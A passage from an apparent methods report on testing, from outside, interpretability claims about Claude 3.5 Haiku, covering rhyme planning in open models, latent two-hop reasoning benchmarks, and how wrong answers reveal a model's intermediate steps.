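Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of this on the Qwen3 models. They steered the models toward a different rhyme as the models wrote second lines, then removed the last word and stopped steering. Given the first line and the altered second line, the models still produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for their own original lines.

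The gap is weaker evidence of backward planning than it looks, because the researchers had kept only couplets that the model had already rhymed. As Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge, this nearly guaranteed a high score for the original lines. An outsider who repeats the comparison should include couplets that failed to rhyme. The 60% is informative on its own, because it shows that these models can often complete a rhyme even when the line was leading to a different ending.

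Online discussions of GPT-3-era models raised doubts about half-written lines in general. Companies train chat models partly by having them write replies and rewarding the better ones, so the models mostly learn to continue their own text. A half-line by someone else may be unlike the text a model continued in training, and this may cause it to rhyme badly. Openings that the model wrote itself for a paired first line reduce this problem because they match its style and are about the same subject.

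Forcing a word can also show whether the ending depends on it. In a small experiment, Maar and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it continue an answer starting with "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". When the researchers added "is" to prompts of this kind, the model never changed its answer to "1", so the verb alone did not determine the number.

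The tester could similarly force "an" after the first line about a bark. If the model switches to another ending, the noun could still change. If it writes "an angry shark", it may have kept the noun and added an adjective to fit the article. But it could also have chosen "shark" only after reading "an", so this test can't show when it first chose the word.

A prefill is most useful when it stops just before a word that makes one rhyme easier to reach than another. After "His hunger was", the word "like" leads easily to "rabbit", while "a" leads more easily to "habit". Anthropic's researchers changed how the line continued from this point by suppressing the model's "rabbit" features. An outsider can't suppress features but can tell the model not to use "rabbit" and check whether "like" becomes less common. If the model improvises the rhyme instead of planning it, the ban should affect only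 the last word.

But the model might respond to the ban by avoiding animals, and with them comparisons, even if it never planned a rhyme. A first line that doesn't rhyme with "rabbit" provides a control. With invented results from 200 replies in each condition, the comparison might look like this:

| First line ends in | "Like" without the ban | "Like" with the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "had to grab it" | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
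| "had to bite" | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The ban lowers the frequency of "like" by 20 points more when "rabbit" would have rhymed. This difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Pure improvisation can't easily explain it either, and late retrieval could explain it only if retrieval started by the fourth word of a seven-word line. This test comes closer to the original claim than the others here, but it still wouldn't show that the model chose the word at the line break.

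The real effect could easily be smaller. If Claude plans in only half of its poems, the average effect over many couplets might fall from 20 points to 10. Halving an effect quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it with the same confidence, so the tester would need 800 replies in each condition instead of 200. Those replies should come from many different couplets, because 800 answers to the carrot line could only show how the model handles that line.

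## What open models show about a closed one

Prompts and prefills can show whether a rhyme influences the words before it, but not where the model holds the rhyme in the meantime. To look for that, outsiders have to use open models. Since Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, several groups have searched for rhyme planning inside Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Their results bear on Claude through an argument from analogy:

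1. An open model shows some behavior, such as writing rhyming couplets.
2. Researchers inspect the open model and find that mechanism M produces the behavior.
3. A closed model shows the same behavior and resembles the open model in the respects that matter for M.
4. The closed model therefore probably uses M too.

The third premise is usually the weakest, because outsiders know little about closed models. The argument can also count against a mechanism. For example, if similar open models rhyme without planning, we have some reason to doubt that the closed model plans.

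Anthropic's steering experiments are more direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku than anything found in another model. Findings from open models matter more for the general claim about Claude models.

### Which similarities matter

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. A model's mechanisms can depend on its architecture (including its size), its training data and the random numbers it started from. A chatbot's mechanisms can also depend on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size or the details of its training, so an outsider can compare it with an open model on few of these factors.

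Even copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point may reach the same capability through different mechanisms, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small open models handle ambiguous words.

Some aspects of a mechanism may carry over from one model to another better than others. Trott lists five respects in which two models' components can correspond: what they do, where in the network they are, when in training they appear, how they interact with other components, and what geometric form they take. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used small models from the open Pythia family, with nine training runs at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

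At every size, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position varied more, especially between sizes. Someone who had studied one Pythia model could therefore have predicted when such heads would appear in another, but less reliably where. These heads are very simple and the models very small, but research on rhyme has found a similar split.

### The carrot prompt in a small model

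Gemma-2-2B appears to improvise the couplet that Haiku planned. It followed the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* searched this small model for features that met two conditions. The feature had to represent a word that the model would write later, and suppressing it had to remove that word from the text and change both the next word and at least one word in between.

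They found no such feature for the couplet. Some features responded to speech sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

The same model did plan during some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. While writing a comma, the model already had a feature active for the "1" that it would need several tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. We therefore can't sort models into those that plan and those that don't, and an analogy about how a closed model rhymes needs evidence from open models writing rhymes.

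### Changing the rhyme from inside

Besides running the regeneration test, Maar and colleagues steered their 23 open models toward new rhymes. For each rhyme family, they averaged a model's internal activity over 85 first lines. The difference between two families' averages gave a direction from one rhyme to the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line and let the model write the second line.

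In one example, given a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B tended to end the second line with "every trick". When steered toward words like "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain". Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

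This doesn't yet show that the models plan. The steering may only have changed the model's record of how the first line ended, as if someone had replaced "brick" with "pain". A model that improvised would then use the altered record to choose a rhyme when it reached the last word. The words in between are better evidence. When Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, the rest of the steered second lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the steering had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

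Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen3. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and used transcoders to find features for the sound of each rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed those features and amplified those of a different rhyme. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is evidence of forward planning, and the effect is fairly strong, since even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

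To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered lines and the original lines, then had the model supply a last word while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines did not seem to prepare for it any better than the original lines did.

The studies' different designs may explain much of the disagreement. Steering was still supplying the new rhyme when Hanna and Ameisen's model produced the last word, so the model needed little help from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the line itself, which makes weak preparation easier to detect. A short phrase near the end of the line could be enough to pass their test.

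Other experiments suggest that much of the preparation happens late in the line. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified features that normally become active near the end of a line of verse, all but the smallest Qwen3 model rhymed more than two tokens early. Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which affected word choice mainly toward the end of the line.

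Planning also became stronger in larger models. In the test with "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Multiplying the features' activity by five made models that had wrongly favored "a" much more likely to write "an". Setting it to zero made models that had correctly favored "an" less likely to write it. Even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article, had an early form of this mechanism.

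The researchers also steered the models toward particular words in ordinary stories. Larger models more often produced coherent text that contained the word and adapted the preceding phrase to fit it, but the 14-billion-parameter model did so in only about 10% of its outputs.

### Where the model holds the rhyme

Anthropic's account of Haiku says more than that the rhyme influences the line. Jacopin divides its central steering result into three claims:

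- **Position:** Steering changes the final word only when researchers apply it at one particular token.
- **Site:** That token is the line break before the second line, several words ahead of the rhyme.
- **Plan:** Features for the planned word are active at the line break before the model starts the line.

The claim about position would be true even of a model that improvised. If researchers push a model toward "green" just before it writes the last word, it may write "green" whether or not it had a plan. The result is evidence of planning because of the claims about the site and the plan.

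Maar and colleagues tried steering on the last word and at the line break. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, although all 23 models had passed the regeneration test.

Ma and Rui examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activity. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

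A probe can read information that the model never uses. The line-break token comes right after the rhyme word, and its activity may encode the sound without affecting the next line. Ma and Rui tested this with a method called activation patching. They took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model processed one first line, they replaced its activity at a single token with the activity from the other, then counted how often the second line it wrote rhymed with that other first line. Each percentage below comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs.

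| Model | New rhyme after replacing activity at the last word | New rhyme after replacing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break. In that model, changes to the last word were effective in the early layers and changes to the line break in later ones, with the switch around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The effect ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs at the best layer, but steering on a larger set of lines showed the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

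Jacopin tested the three claims on four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of a model, an open transcoder and a rhyme. In every combination, steering was effective at a single position, as the first claim predicts. But that position was the end of the prompt or the token before it, next to where the rhyme word would go. Steering with random features also had its largest effects there, so the location may show only where the next word is easiest to influence. In five of the seven combinations, the effect was too small to change the text noticeably.

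These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models little to plan, so Jacopin ran another experiment in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to compose the whole line. This produced 8,640 lines under four conditions, including one without steering. Steering strongly affected the start of the line, but the effect didn't last. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B and suppressed the original rhyme, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the line typically still ended in the original rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about". Steering at the line break did not reliably change the rhyme in any of the four setups.

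In a final experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which used no transcoders, Jacopin replaced all the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. For comparison, Anthropic reported 70% for injected words in Haiku.

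An earlier paper on the same models shows that a partial match can easily look like a replication. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that steering Gemma 2 2B at one position raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. The graph had the same sharp spike as Anthropic's, and the first version of the paper presented it as a replication of the planning site. A note added in July 2026 explains that the spike was at the end of the prompt and that the same steering did nothing at the line break.

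### Why the results disagree

Scale is one possible explanation. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times as large as the models in these experiments, and small models may choose their rhymes later. This fits the growth of planning in Qwen3 and the difference between Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. But size alone can't explain the results, because Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of the line break, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B used it. Jacopin suggested in an earlier paper that the number of layers might matter more than the number of parameters, but that idea came from comparing two models that also differed in their training data.

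Post-training may matter too, since instruction-trained models generally did better in Maar and colleagues' tests. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why some kinds of training would encourage planning. When a model learns to predict existing text, a badly chosen word doesn't affect what follows, because the model continues from the correct text. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing must continue from the words it chose, including bad ones. If this is right, a heavily post-trained chatbot might plan more than an open model of the same size, but no one has yet tested the explanation on couplets.

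The tools also affect the results. Anthropic started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backward, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Jacopin had no such tracing tool for the open transcoders, which had at most 2.5 million features. Jacopin instead looked for features that push the output toward a rhyming word. This search favors features that act just before the word appears and could miss a plan stored in another form.

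Small choices also had large effects. In one Qwen3 model, swapping one injected feature for another raised the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Jacopin's earlier paper reported that six other methods had failed to produce the intended rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. One resembled the steering that worked for Maar and colleagues, but Jacopin applied it at the end of the prompt instead of at the end of the first line.

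This objection applies less to the patching experiments, which don't require a list of features. They make it unlikely that the Gemma 2 2B result arose only because the right features weren't found.

Finally, the researchers mean different things by planning. Maar and colleagues call it universal in their models because a rhyme set at the end of the first line affects the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter standard for backward planning and find little of it in Qwen3's couplets. Ma and Rui test whether the rhyme has moved to the line break. Qwen3-14B passes the first test, largely fails the second and fails the third, but these results don't contradict each other.

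Jacopin calls the overall result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". The experiments found no plan at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin says the models may be too small, the tools may be unable to detect the plan, or the models may improvise. None of these explanations would make Anthropic's finding about Haiku false, and at least one open model, Gemma-3-27B, does use the line break in the way Anthropic described. However, Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B suggest that the boundary doesn't lie at a single model size.

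### What carries over to Claude

Evidence from open models supports the claim that a rhyme can shape the words before it. Maar and colleagues found this effect in four groups of models from three companies, most strongly in the larger models. Even without Anthropic's study, a tester would have good reason to expect some rhyme planning in a current Claude model. It is less certain how early the planning starts, since most of the evidence from open models concerns the last few words of a line.

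Results from open models give less support to the claim that the closed model plans a particular word. Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit", whereas the open models mostly seem to carry forward the sound of the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a model choose between "night" and "light", steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Larger models may plan specific words more reliably, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

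The site varies from model to model. Suppose a tester wants to use the open models to estimate the chance that a newer Claude model holds its rhyme at the line break. Laplace's rule of succession offers a rough estimate. If k of the n models examined so far have a property, the chance that the next one has it is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated chance that Claude relies on the line break depends almost entirely on which open models it is compared with. One of Ma and Rui's 14 models relied on it, so the rule of succession gives 2/16, or about 13%. If only the largest model in each family is a fair comparison, the figure is 2/5, or 40%. If the tester thinks Claude most resembles Gemma models with at least 9 billion parameters, two of the three examined use the line break, and the estimate rises to 60%. The rule assumes that the next model comes from the same population as the others, and nobody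 knows which population Claude belongs to.

This uncertainty matters little for tests through a public interface, because the site may hardly affect the text. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still planned its rhymes well with either one available, though not quite as well as with both, and did poorly only when it lost both. A tester reading the couplets would find it very hard to tell which token the model had used.

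### When an analogue should raise confidence

Agreement between model families is stronger evidence than agreement within one. The six Qwen3 models that Ma and Rui tested share a developer and much of their design, so six similar results may reflect a single decision by Alibaba. If Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all use a mechanism despite their different training, it is more likely to be a common solution to the task. All three families show the influence of the rhyme on earlier words, but not all of them show the use of the line break.

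A trend across open models of increasing scale also helps in judging whether a more capable closed model has a mechanism. If the mechanism is absent at 1 billion parameters, weak at 8 billion and strong at 30 billion, its absence from the smallest model is little evidence that Claude lacks it. Ideally, the trend would appear in several model families and continue up to models about as capable as the closed one. Hanna and Ameisen's trend for backward planning in couplets stops at 14 billion parameters, where the effect is still weak, so extending it to Claude takes a good deal of guesswork.

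The open and closed models should also behave alike on the same prompts, in ways that depend on the mechanism. Gemma-2-2B and Haiku both rhymed the carrot line, but that isn't enough. A more informative comparison would use the test that forbids the word "rabbit" and checks whether "like" becomes less common. The tester could start with open models whose mechanisms researchers have studied, such as a Qwen3 model that retrieves the rhyme late. If that model still writes "like" as often, but a Claude model given the same prompts writes it much less often, late retrieval becomes a less plausible explanation for Claude.

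Open models are useful even if they work differently from Claude. A tester can run a test on an open model known to lack the claimed mechanism and measure how often it passes, which gives one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Most of Maar and colleagues' models passed the regeneration test even though steering at the line break had little effect on them. A pass from Claude would therefore be almost no evidence that it holds its rhymes at the line break.

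## Two-step questions and the memorized answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorized the connection, since plenty of text mentions Dallas and Austin together. Both routes produce the same word, so testing for the two steps from outside requires questions that the model is unlikely to answer from memory or on which the two routes lead to different answers.

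### The evidence inside Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes operating at once. In the attribution graph, the two-step route ran through "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the model itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, but the general capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", the general capital features weakened and "Texas" stayed active. We would expect this if the model works out the state and the kind of answer separately and then combines them.

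Replacing Texas features with California features, as described earlier, made the model answer "Sacramento", which is more direct evidence for the middle step. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger injection.

All these experiments used one prompt and close variants of it. Outsiders can use new questions to test the study's broader claim that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps "in its head".

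Researchers call this ability latent multi-hop reasoning: the model combines two or more facts without writing any intermediate step. Each fact is a hop. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The song is the source entity, John Lennon is the bridge entity, and Yoko Ono is the target entity, or answer. If r₁ stands for "performer of" and r₂ for "spouse of", the answer is

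r₂(r₁(Imagine)) = r₂(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono

In the Dallas question, the bridge entity is Texas. A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without combining the two facts.

### Excluding shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" without working out that the year was 1984, either because that name often appears near hers or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

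Their test, called SOCRATES, excludes shortcuts with four checks:

1. Ask for each fact separately, and count only the questions for which the model knows both.
2. Drop any question whose source and answer appear together in the training text. Companies rarely publish that text, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead.
3. Ask the question again without the specific name, for example by putting "the person" in place of "Scarlett Johansson". If the model still gives the right answer, it may be guessing, so drop the question.
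4. Tell the model to fill in a blank without reasoning, and drop replies that state the bridge entity or list several possible answers.

The model's score is the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly.

The Dallas question would fail the second check, and so would most questions in an earlier dataset called Compositional Celebrities. For 85% of that dataset's questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document from a single public collection. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. When Yang and colleagues built a comparison set with the same types of question but none of their precautions, models scored about three times as high on average.

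SOCRATES has 7,232 questions, and the researchers gave them to 41 models. The two best closed models had very uneven results:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall score of 8% mostly reflects questions in which the bridge is a year. These make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, because the second check removed most of the others. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions, but they are more relevant to the Dallas claim, since a state is much more like a country than like a year. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, so it was able to combine the facts when it could write the year down first.

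Nobody outside the companies can be sure that the second check caught every pair in a closed model's training text. Yang and colleagues searched Google for further pairs, and the high scores on certain question types persisted. They also examined OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public, at 557 points during its training. For 110 questions, it gave both facts correctly at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and for 12 of the 13 it learned the separate facts before the combined answer. The source and the answer had never appeared together in any training sequence, so memorized pairs can't explain these few successes.

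### Teaching the model invented facts

A tester can avoid the problem of unknown training text by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models to answer such questions, while for the other 243 the models saw only the separate facts.

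Two of the four models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. So this kind of experiment is possible on a closed model if its developer offers fine-tuning.

All four models learned the individual facts, and they did well on the 243 new two-step questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order in which a model's layers store the two facts. If the model stores Russ's marriage in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, it will identify Hay only after passing the layer where it could have looked up the birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in a workable order, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama 3 8B by training layers 0 to 12 on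 the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second. Accuracy stayed at about chance level.

Models could, however, combine the two facts when both had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. Llama 3 8B could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning which programming language a fictional person liked best, it could sometimes name the language's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65%, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. No text could have linked the fictional people to those answers, so Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning.

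They suspected that two new facts fail to combine because the model learns "Hay" as something to say and can't use it to look up another fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) later supported this. It took two-step questions and replaced the model's internal activity at the end of the bridge's description with its activity for the bridge's own name. For a question about someone's country, the replacement would come from a sentence such as "This is about Japan". Without any new training, the model then answered correctly 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 43% to 51% when it had to find the bridge itself. The second step still worked after fine-tuning, but the model was giving it the wrong input.

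Practice at combining facts may also matter. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", using a set of 100,000 individuals. Models nearly always failed when X had been left out of the two-step questions used in training, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

A failure with invented facts is therefore much weaker evidence than a success. It may only show that fine-tuning stored the new facts in a form the model can't use, so we can infer little from it about the facts the model learned in its original training.

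### From 2024 to 2026

The results from 2024 made latent reasoning look like a basic weakness of language models. Researchers called it the compositionality gap, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as failing two-step questions despite knowing both facts. The review also notes that a model may retrieve the bridge entity correctly but not use it in later layers.

Newer models are much better at such questions. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions built from unrelated facts, while the much older GPT-4 answered 10% and 4%. A typical two-step question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Mozart's age at death. The answers varied enough across questions that always giving the most common one would have scored below 5%.

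Gemini achieved those scores when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. These carry no information about the answer, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. Without the numbers, it scored 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its reasoning, so there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went unnoticed.

Many of these questions used a number as the bridge, and some asked who won a Nobel Prize in a particular year. SOCRATES included questions about Nobel winners in the year of someone's birth, and the best models of 2024 failed on nearly all its year questions. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the best models no longer fail at the type of question that produced the pessimistic results.

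Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, did very poorly on the two-step questions from January 2026. This counts against reading "routinely" to mean that Haiku could combine any two facts it knew. It doesn't contradict the Dallas finding, because a model might be able to combine facts through familiar places long before it can do so through arbitrary numbers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered questions with more than two steps. One chain went from Belgrade to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as a capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube only as a river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score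 fell to 20%. The API reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

We would expect this decline if Astra works through the chain and can fail at each step, although longer questions are also harder to understand. Astra passes its internal activity through some of its layers more than once. This may help with the order problem, because facts stored in early layers become available again after the model has found the bridge. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

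In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured unwritten reasoning more broadly. They gave 14 models 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and prevented them from reasoning in writing. They then estimated how long a person takes to do the tasks that each model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. For frontier models, this time had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

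Astra did so well on most of the same tasks that its limit was hard to estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports at least 98% accuracy on ten of the task sets. On one that chains up to ten lookups, Astra scored 100%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. A direct calculation from the short-answer tasks gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. They believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour. A reader objected that nothing justified assuming complete failure, and preferred to say only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes.

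Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks partly test memory, and their figures cover many kinds of reasoning besides combining facts. Even so, the low scores from 2024 now seem to describe only the models of that time, and a tester should expect the best current models to combine two well-known facts. Another correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached it.

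### Predicting the wrong answers

A sharper test is to predict the model's mistakes. Suppose a tester asks a closed model, with hidden reasoning turned off, for the capital of the state containing each of 1,000 small towns. The tester also asks separately which state each town is in and what that state's capital is. Say, to use invented numbers, that the model names the right state for 90% of the towns and the right capital for 80% of the states it names. If it answers the combined question by taking the same two steps, it should be right about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

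This multiplication assumes that the two steps fail independently, meaning the model is just as likely to know the capital when it has the state wrong as when it has the state right. That may be false, for example if it knows both the towns and the capitals of large states better. But the assumption makes little difference here, because the share of towns for which both steps succeed can only range from 70%, if the failures never overlap, to 80%, if they overlap as much as possible.

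It matters more whether each step works as well within the combined question as it does alone. Balesni and colleagues' mixed experiment shows that it may not. The two steps succeeded 99% and 65% of the time on their own, so both should have succeeded in at least 64% of the combined questions, no matter how the failures overlapped. The model answered only about 20% correctly, as if it had carried the first step's answer into the second in only three cases out of ten. A score well below 72% would therefore not show that the model had memorized its answers. A score near 72% would fit the two-step account, but a model that had memorized 72% of the answers would score the same.

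The individual answers are more informative. If the model goes through the state, its separate replies predict its answer for every town:

| State, asked separately | Capital of that state, asked separately | Share of towns, if independent | Predicted answer to the combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | The correct capital |
| Right | Wrong | 18% | The same wrong city as before |
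| Wrong | Right | 8% | The capital of the wrong state |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | The wrong city it gave for the wrong state |

The tester can count the towns in each row directly, so these predictions do not need the independence assumption.

The third row is especially useful. Suppose the model answers "California" when asked which state a small Texas town is in. When asked for the capital of the town's state, it should answer "Sacramento" if it works through the state, and "Austin" if it has memorized a link between the town and Austin. "Sacramento" would be the same kind of evidence as the wrong answer that Lindsey and colleagues produced by swapping features, except that here the wrong state comes from the model's own mistake.

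Guessing could also produce some matches, since California is a popular guess and Sacramento a well-known capital. To measure this, the tester can shuffle the list, pairing each town with the wrong state the model gave for another town, and count the matches again. Suppose the model names the capital of its wrong state for 56 of the 80 towns in the third row, and only 4 answers match after shuffling. Guessing would then be a poor explanation, and the likelihood ratio would strongly favor the two-step account. If another 16 answers named the correct capital, the model might also have a direct route from town to capital, as Haiku did for Dallas.

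Three precautions would make the result more convincing:

- Use only towns that the model puts in the same wrong state every time. If its answers vary, it may use a different state in the combined question.
- Check for shortcuts to the wrong answer as well as the right one. If California has a town of the same name, the model may have seen that name near "Sacramento" and need no intermediate step.
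- Count replies that name the state itself separately, because stopping halfway is a different mistake from following the wrong bridge.

Open models often answer a two-step question with the result of the first step, called the bridge. *Back Attention* (2025) studied questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared the correct answer, Leopold, with the bridge, Maria (Mozart's mother), and with Constanze (Mozart's wife), the answer that skips the first step. In 568 such cases, the model preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time, the bridge 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first step 5.3%. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, 25% to 56% of the errors that fine-tuned models made on two-step questions named the bridge, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Such a reply suggests that the model found the bridge, but not that it can use the bridge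 to find anything else.

The separate questions can also mislead the tester about which bridge the model uses. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned model could state a new fact but still use the old fact in its second step. For example, a model that has learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan might still name the leader of that person's former country. If a tester finds few wrong-bridge answers, the model may have memorized its answers, or it may have used a different bridge from the one it stated. The second explanation is less likely for facts that the model learned only in its original training.

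No one appears to have published a count of wrong-bridge answers for a closed model. An easier experiment would be to write "Suppose Dallas were in California" in the prompt and ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer "Sacramento" would show that the model can replace one state with another. It would not show that the model can find the bridge internally, which is the part of the claim in question, because the prompt supplies the bridge.

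### What the answers can't show about Texas

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model could treat "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and go from a city to a capital without representing the state. This is easy to imagine for Dallas. It is harder to see how a single relation could give the right capital for a town that never appeared near that capital in the training text, and harder still to see why, when the model places a town in the wrong state, it would give that state's capital. Such results would be good evidence that the model combines a fact about the town with a fact about the state.

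The replies would not show that the model has a "Texas" feature. Any internal state that towns in Texas share, and that leads to "Austin" when the question is about capitals, would produce the same replies. The replies also would not show whether the model identifies Texas while it processes the town's name or only at the end of the question.

Open models provide some evidence that a bridge is present when a model combines facts. Yang and colleagues took Mistral 7B's internal activity at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into another prompt, and checked whether the model then wrote the bridge. The model did so more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year, which matches the difference in the models' scores. A bridge can be present without affecting the answer, but the California swap is evidence against this for the Dallas prompt.

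## What arithmetic errors reveal about how a model adds

A model's wrong sums can be evidence about how it adds, just as the capital it names after placing a town in the wrong state is evidence about the steps it took. Different methods of adding lead to different mistakes, and a tester can work out those mistakes by hand before sending any prompts.

The claim to test is Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, such as 36 and 59, along two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorized a table of one-digit sums. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

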